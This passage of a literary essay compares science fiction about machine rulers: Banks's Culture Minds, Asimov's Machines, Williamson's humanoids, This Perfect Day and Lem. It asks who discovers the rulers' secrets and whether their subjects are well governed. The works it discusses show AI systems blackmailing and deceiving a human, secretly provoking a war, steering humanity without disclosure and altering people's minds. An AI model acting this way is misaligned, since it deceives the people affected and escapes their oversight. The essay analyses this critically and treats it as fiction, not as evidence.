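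The end of *The Player of Games* (1988) is the hardest scene to reconcile with that view. Gurgeh, a bored champion of board games, cheats in a match, and a small robot blackmails him into a mission abroad, where his skill helps to bring down a cruel empire. The narrator finally reveals that it was both the blackmailer and the helpful robot that travelled with him, and that the Minds' agents had arranged the whole thing. Gurgeh goes home without learning this, so he doesn't know he has anything to complain about.

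In *Excession* (1996), one group of Minds secretly provokes a war and other Minds expose them. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that, for the human characters, the plot is "played out over their heads by the Minds". A fault in the rulers comes to light and has consequences, but ordinary citizens have almost no part in it.

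### Who finds out, and how

Most of these plots need an independent vantage point, which the author supplies through an outsider, a misfit or a failed dose.

| Story | Who finds out | What makes it possible | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | John | He grew up outside | Nothing |
| *The Machine Stops* | Kuno | He trains his body and climbs out | Nothing; the Machine fails by itself |
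| "With Folded Hands" | Sledge | He built the humanoids | Nothing |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Calvin | She reasons from small anomalies | Nothing; she approves |
| *This Perfect Day* | Chip | A smaller dose | He destroys the computer |
| *The Futurological Congress* | Tichy | He comes from an earlier time and sniffs an antidote | Nothing; he wakes up |
| *The Player of Games* | Only the reader | The narrator confesses | Nothing |

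Asimov's story is the exception, because Calvin is neither a rebel nor a stranger and nobody has escaped the Machines' influence. An earlier story in the book leaves open whether Byerley himself is a robot. Calvin has only some odd production figures and a lifetime of studying robots to go on, and she admits that she is guessing. Gurgeh has no outside view either, so Banks has to tell the reader directly.

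The misfits are plausible. If the treatments failed on one person in a million, a world of five billion would contain 5,000 people like Chip. It is much less likely that one of them would reach the computer with a bomb. Chip is the only character in the seven stories who fixes anything, which suggests that authors find it easier to imagine someone noticing a problem than fixing it.

### Whether the subjects are well governed

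Some readers think Calvin is right. Asimov Reviews sums up her answer as a better future than humanity could manage on its own. These readers have good grounds in the text, since the Machines' opponents lose influence but not their livelihoods. A ruined factory owner, for example, gets another job. Calvin's best argument is that humanity never had a say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war. But people could study and openly debate those forces, whereas the Machines keep their plans secret.

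The story can't settle whether the subjects are well governed. Calvin says that a caste system might be best for humanity, and that the Machines would then have to lead people there without telling them. Machines that were wrong about this would act the same way, including refusing to explain. Her theory also fits any production figures, because she holds that the Machines allow for disobedience in advance. To judge the Machines' rule, a reader would need to see the subjects learn the plan and respond to it, but Asimov ends the story before anyone else knows.

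Williamson shows what people think before the humanoids change their minds, and most are horrified. His sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), is less clear. The Kirkus review calls it more hopeful, and its hero comes to accept the robots, but only after others have altered his mind. The reader therefore has the same problem as anyone trying to judge Ines's vote.

Banks gives more evidence. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the charge that machines rule the Culture comes from the hero, who fights against it and is not governed by the Minds. Whole factions have left the Culture over disagreements, and people who stay know that they could leave too. These facts nearly meet some of the tests of legitimate change, but the deception of Gurgeh is evidence against the Culture. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, says that the Culture, like every utopia, has its "dark places and puzzles".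 If Gurgeh had learned the truth and said whether he minded, his answer would have been better evidence than his contentment, though still only about one man.

### What a plot cannot show

Fiction cannot show how likely any of this is, because the author decides what happens. Asimov and Williamson started from nearly the same rule and reached opposite endings, and neither ending is evidence about real machines. Barnouw (1979), in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, praises Lem as a commentator on the difficulties of complex, vulnerable societies. Lem's stories can help a reader see how a check might fail, as when an antidote reveals only another illusion, but they give no basis for estimating how often that would happen.

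Fiction is also a biased sample. It contains too many bad rulers because a benevolent ruler with happy subjects makes a dull novel unless something is wrong. It also contains too many subjects who discover the fault, because a society in which nobody notices it is almost as hard to write about, with no character to investigate or challenge the ruler.
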